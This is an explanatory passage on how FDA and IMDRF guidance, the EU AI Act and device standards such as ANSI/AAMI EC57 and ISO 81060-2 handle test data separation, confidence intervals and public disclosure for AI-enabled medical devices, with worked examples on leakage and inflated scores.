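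IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (draft, April 2026) covers the whole life of a device. It refers back to the fourth principle and recommends validation data that are independent of the development data and representative of the intended patients. But it describes external validation more loosely, giving the example of "validating the model on a dataset that is separate from training data". Read on its own, that example would allow the random window split, since none of the 9,000 test windows is in the training set.

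The draft is more helpful on models that a maker gets from someone else. IMDRF advises makers to examine where such a model came from, document its known limitations and consider how gaps in the available information could affect safety. With an EEG foundation model, for example, the maker may not know whether the test patients' recordings were in the pretraining data. IMDRF also advises makers to prevent duplicates when combining data from several sources.

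### FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

The most detailed text is the draft guidance FDA published in January 2025. It was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it was among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. According to MedTech Dive, it had been on a lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, to be finished if resources allowed.

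FDA uses four terms where most developers use three:

| Use of the data | Usual name in machine learning | FDA's term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitting the weights | Training set | Training data |
| Choosing settings and when to stop | Validation set | Tuning data |
| Checking the model during development | Internal test set | Tuning evaluation data |
| Checking the finished device | External test set | Test data |

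The last 15% of a 70/15/15 split often belongs in the third row, because the developers could look at the results and then change the network.

In a submission, the maker should describe how it divided the development data, what it used each part for, and what controls kept the test data away from the developers. It should also justify calling the test external validation. FDA asks about differences between the version tested and the version released, so that nobody can adjust the model in response to the test results without the agency's agreement.

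A single test site is generally not enough. FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Three sites are much better than one, but they give little information about how much performance varies between hospitals. Suppose the patch's accuracy at three hospitals has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If accuracies across hospitals follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 2 to 25 points, even if each hospital has enough patients to make its own sampling error negligible.

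FDA also asks makers to process test data only in ways that match the final device. This would rule out two of the leaks described earlier, filtering a recording backwards and scaling it by the whole night's standard deviation, because a patch working in real time can do neither.

Many devices reject signals that are too noisy to analyse. FDA warns that the rejected cases may really be the difficult ones, so an aggressive quality check can make a device look better than it is. It recommends reporting the share of rejected cases and repeating the analysis on the assumption that the device would have got all of them wrong. For two hypothetical versions of the patch, each tested on 900 abnormal windows, the results could be:

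| | Strict quality check | Lenient quality check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal windows rejected | 90 | 9 |
| Flagged among the rest | 690 of 810 | 720 of 891 |
| Sensitivity without rejected windows | 85% | 81% |
| Sensitivity if all rejected windows count as missed | 77% | 80% |

The strict version has the higher sensitivity on paper but finds 30 fewer abnormal windows.

Under the draft, as in the earlier section, confidence intervals should account for the correlation within patients when a test has several observations per patient, for example by bootstrap. FDA generally doesn't accept a primary analysis that ignores the uncertainty in the score. A maker can instead set a performance goal in advance and require the lower end of the interval to exceed it, as in the multisite ECG test. The patch that diagnosed eight of nine patients correctly would fail a goal of 80% accuracy, because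 the lower end of its interval is below 80%.

FDA also expects manufacturers to compare the device with a clinician, another validated device or standard care, using the same patients. For the Hypotension Prediction Index, the comparison could be with the blood pressure already on the monitor.

### Which rules bind

None of these texts is law. IMDRF describes its 2026 draft as neither regulation nor guidance. FDA says that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation, and that a maker can take another approach if it satisfies the law. That will remain true when the draft becomes final. But a maker can't simply ignore the recommendations, because FDA can ask for more information during its review and the maker needs a favourable decision.

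The law is less detailed. A manufacturer must show substantial equivalence in a 510(k) and validate the design under the quality rules. But FDA generally doesn't check compliance with those rules during a 510(k) review, so clearance doesn't show that an inspector has examined how the developers separated their data.

Some device types have special controls, which are binding requirements for that type alone. The Hypotension Prediction Index belongs to a type covered by 21 CFR 870.2210, which requires validation on an independent data set and a summary of the clinical data, including how the maker separated the data. This requirement can't prevent every kind of bias, because a maker can still choose easy non-events from an independent data set.

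In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence but doesn't prescribe how to divide data for a neural network. The 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk systems to have training, validation and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. An AI-enabled medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. The Act defines testing data as data used to evaluate a system independently before it goes on the market.

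The Act doesn't explicitly require the test patients to be new, so whether to split the data by window or by patient depends on how the maker interprets "independent". The Act also uses "validation data" to mean the data for tuning, a usage that FDA asks makers to avoid. A company that sells the patch in both the EU and the US therefore needs to define "validation" in each file.

As adopted, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

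### Standards for particular devices

Technical standards specify some details that the general texts leave open. They are voluntary unless a regulation makes them compulsory, but a maker can support a submission by declaring that its device conforms to an FDA-recognised standard.

ANSI/AAMI EC57, the main standard for arrhythmia software, covers the unit of analysis but not how to divide patients. It requires developers to report results for each recording, along with two kinds of summary: gross statistics, which weight every heartbeat equally, and average statistics, which weight every recording equally.

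The two can differ a lot. Suppose one test patient has 700 abnormal beats and the patch finds 665 of them (95%). Seven others have ten abnormal beats each, and the patch finds four of each ten. The gross sensitivity is 693 out of 770, or 90%. The average sensitivity is

(95% + 7 × 40%) / 8 = 47%.

The second figure is a better estimate of how the device will perform on a new patient, because the first describes the beats in this test set, most of which came from one patient.

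EC57 testing uses public databases, including the MIT-BIH recordings. Because any developer can download them, a good EC57 result is convincing only if the developer also states that it didn't train the model on recordings from the same patients.

ISO 81060-2, the standard for testing automatic blood pressure cuffs, calls for at least 85 people, normally with three readings each. The errors across all 255 readings must have a mean within 5 mmHg of zero and a standard deviation of at most 8 mmHg. A second criterion limits the standard deviation of the 85 people's average errors. If the mean error is zero, the limit is 6.95 mmHg, which puts 85% of these averages within 10 mmHg of zero (10 / 1.44 = 6.95).

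The second criterion catches devices that are consistently wrong for some people. Suppose a monitor's error varies between people with a standard deviation of 7.5 mmHg and between readings from one person with a standard deviation of 2.5. Then:

| Criterion | Calculation | Standard deviation | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All readings | √(7.5² + 2.5²) | 7.9 mmHg | 8 mmHg |
| Average for each person | √(7.5² + 2.5²/3) | 7.6 mmHg | 6.95 mmHg |

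The monitor passes the first criterion and fails the second. Papers on cuffless monitors often compare the monitors' errors only with the limits of 5 and 8 mmHg. The standard also has requirements for the people tested, their range of blood pressures and the reference measurements, so meeting those two limits on windows from a database isn't enough to pass it.

Even the full test is poorly suited to calibrated monitors, because a monitor with a broken sensor could meet both limits by repeating its calibration reading. If a resting person's readings vary with a standard deviation of 4 mmHg during the session, the broken monitor's errors have a standard deviation of √(4² + 4²) = 5.7 mmHg, or √(4² + 4²/3) = 4.6 mmHg for averages over three readings.

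IEEE 1708, a standard for wearable cuffless monitors, therefore adds tests after the wearer's pressure has moved away from the calibration value and after some time has passed. FDA similarly writes in its draft that devices that monitor a patient over time and need periodic recalibration may need a stability study and a study of how well they track changes.

These standards cover tests of the finished device, not how the developers trained it. This matters less for blood pressure than for heartbeats, because a maker usually recruits people for an ISO or IEEE test. If none of them took part in development, the test data are already separated from the training data by patient.

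### What the public gets to see

FDA publishes a summary for most of the devices it authorises. For a 510(k), the law requires the summary to give enough detail for readers to understand why the agency found the device substantially equivalent. FDA's draft would have the maker explain more, but its lists of what to explain differ for the three main audiences: FDA's reviewers, who get the submission; users, who get the labelling; and the public, who can read the summary.

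| Fact about the test | Submission | Labelling | Public summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size and source of the test data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the maker ensured independence from training data | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| How the maker divided the development data | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Repeated measurements | Yes, when calculating intervals | Yes | Not listed |
| Confidence intervals | Yes | Yes, for all performance estimates | Measures of uncertainty, where applicable |
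| Cases that the quality check rejected | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

A reader would need both the labelling and the public summary to find out whether the test patients were new and whether each contributed many windows. FDA also suggests an optional model card, a short standardised description of the model, which would list accuracy, its 95% confidence interval and the sample size together.

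Even a summary that covers everything on the list could be unclear. The maker of the patch might report a test set size of "9,000" and state that the test data were "independent of the training data". Those statements could describe either 9,000 random windows from patients in the training set or 9,000 windows from nine new patients. FDA could remove this ambiguity in the final guidance by asking how many of the test patients also appear in the development data.

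If a summary gives a confidence interval, a reader can sometimes work out which unit the maker used. For an accuracy of p with an interval of plus or minus h, the number of independent observations that would give the same interval is roughly

n = p(1 − p) × (1.96 / h)².

Suppose the patch's summary reports an accuracy of 93.5% plus or minus 0.5 points. The formula gives about 9,300 independent samples, close to the number of windows, so the maker almost certainly treated the windows as independent. If the interval is instead plus or minus 3.6 points, the formula gives about 180, which suggests that the maker allowed for the correlation within patients. This check can't detect leakage, because a maker can calculate a correct interval around an inflated score. It also works poorly for scores near 100%, where intervals aren't symmetric.

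Some 510(k) devices have no public summary because the maker can instead file a statement promising to provide the safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks in writing. The maker can withhold patient identifiers, trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and the same exclusions apply to public summaries.

A fact missing from a summary is therefore weak evidence about the test. FDA's reviewers may have seen the list of sites, the division of the patients and the analysis of rejected recordings, and found them satisfactory. But an outsider can't assume that the reviewers asked for them. The draft guidance is recent and isn't binding, so reviewers may have asked different questions about a device that FDA cleared several years ago.

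### How many devices have trials

Lunde (2026) looked for clinical evidence outside the summaries by searching a public trial register and a database of medical papers for each of the 1,357 AI-enabled devices that FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
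| Evaluation of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

The true numbers are probably somewhat higher, because a company may register a trial under a project name before the product has its final name, and a search for the product would miss it. The count of 12 devices with publications is also surprisingly low, and may refer only to papers that report the registered trials. Most AI-enabled devices on FDA's list analyse images, so the shares could be different for devices that analyse ECG or EEG. Still, very few of these devices have public evidence from a registered prospective trial, and that conclusion would not change much unless the search had missed most of the trials.

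Lunde blames the incentives, the regulatory route and the difficulty of running trials at several centres. A maker can often show substantial equivalence without measuring whether patients live longer or stay out of hospital.

The count can't show how many of the 1,357 devices have inflated test scores. A maker could freeze its network and test it once on archived ECGs from five hospitals that weren't involved in development. That would be a sound test of accuracy, but it wouldn't appear in the table because it is neither prospective nor a trial of outcomes. Such a test may be enough for some devices. For example, software that measures an ECG interval as accurately as a cardiologist doesn't obviously need a trial that measures deaths.

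A trial doesn't rule out an inflated score either. The randomised trials of the Hypotension Prediction Index measured what happened when anaesthetists received the alarms and a treatment plan, not how often the alarms were right.

A hospital considering the patch can ask the maker for the facts missing from the public record. A maker that followed FDA's draft will already have most of them in its submission.
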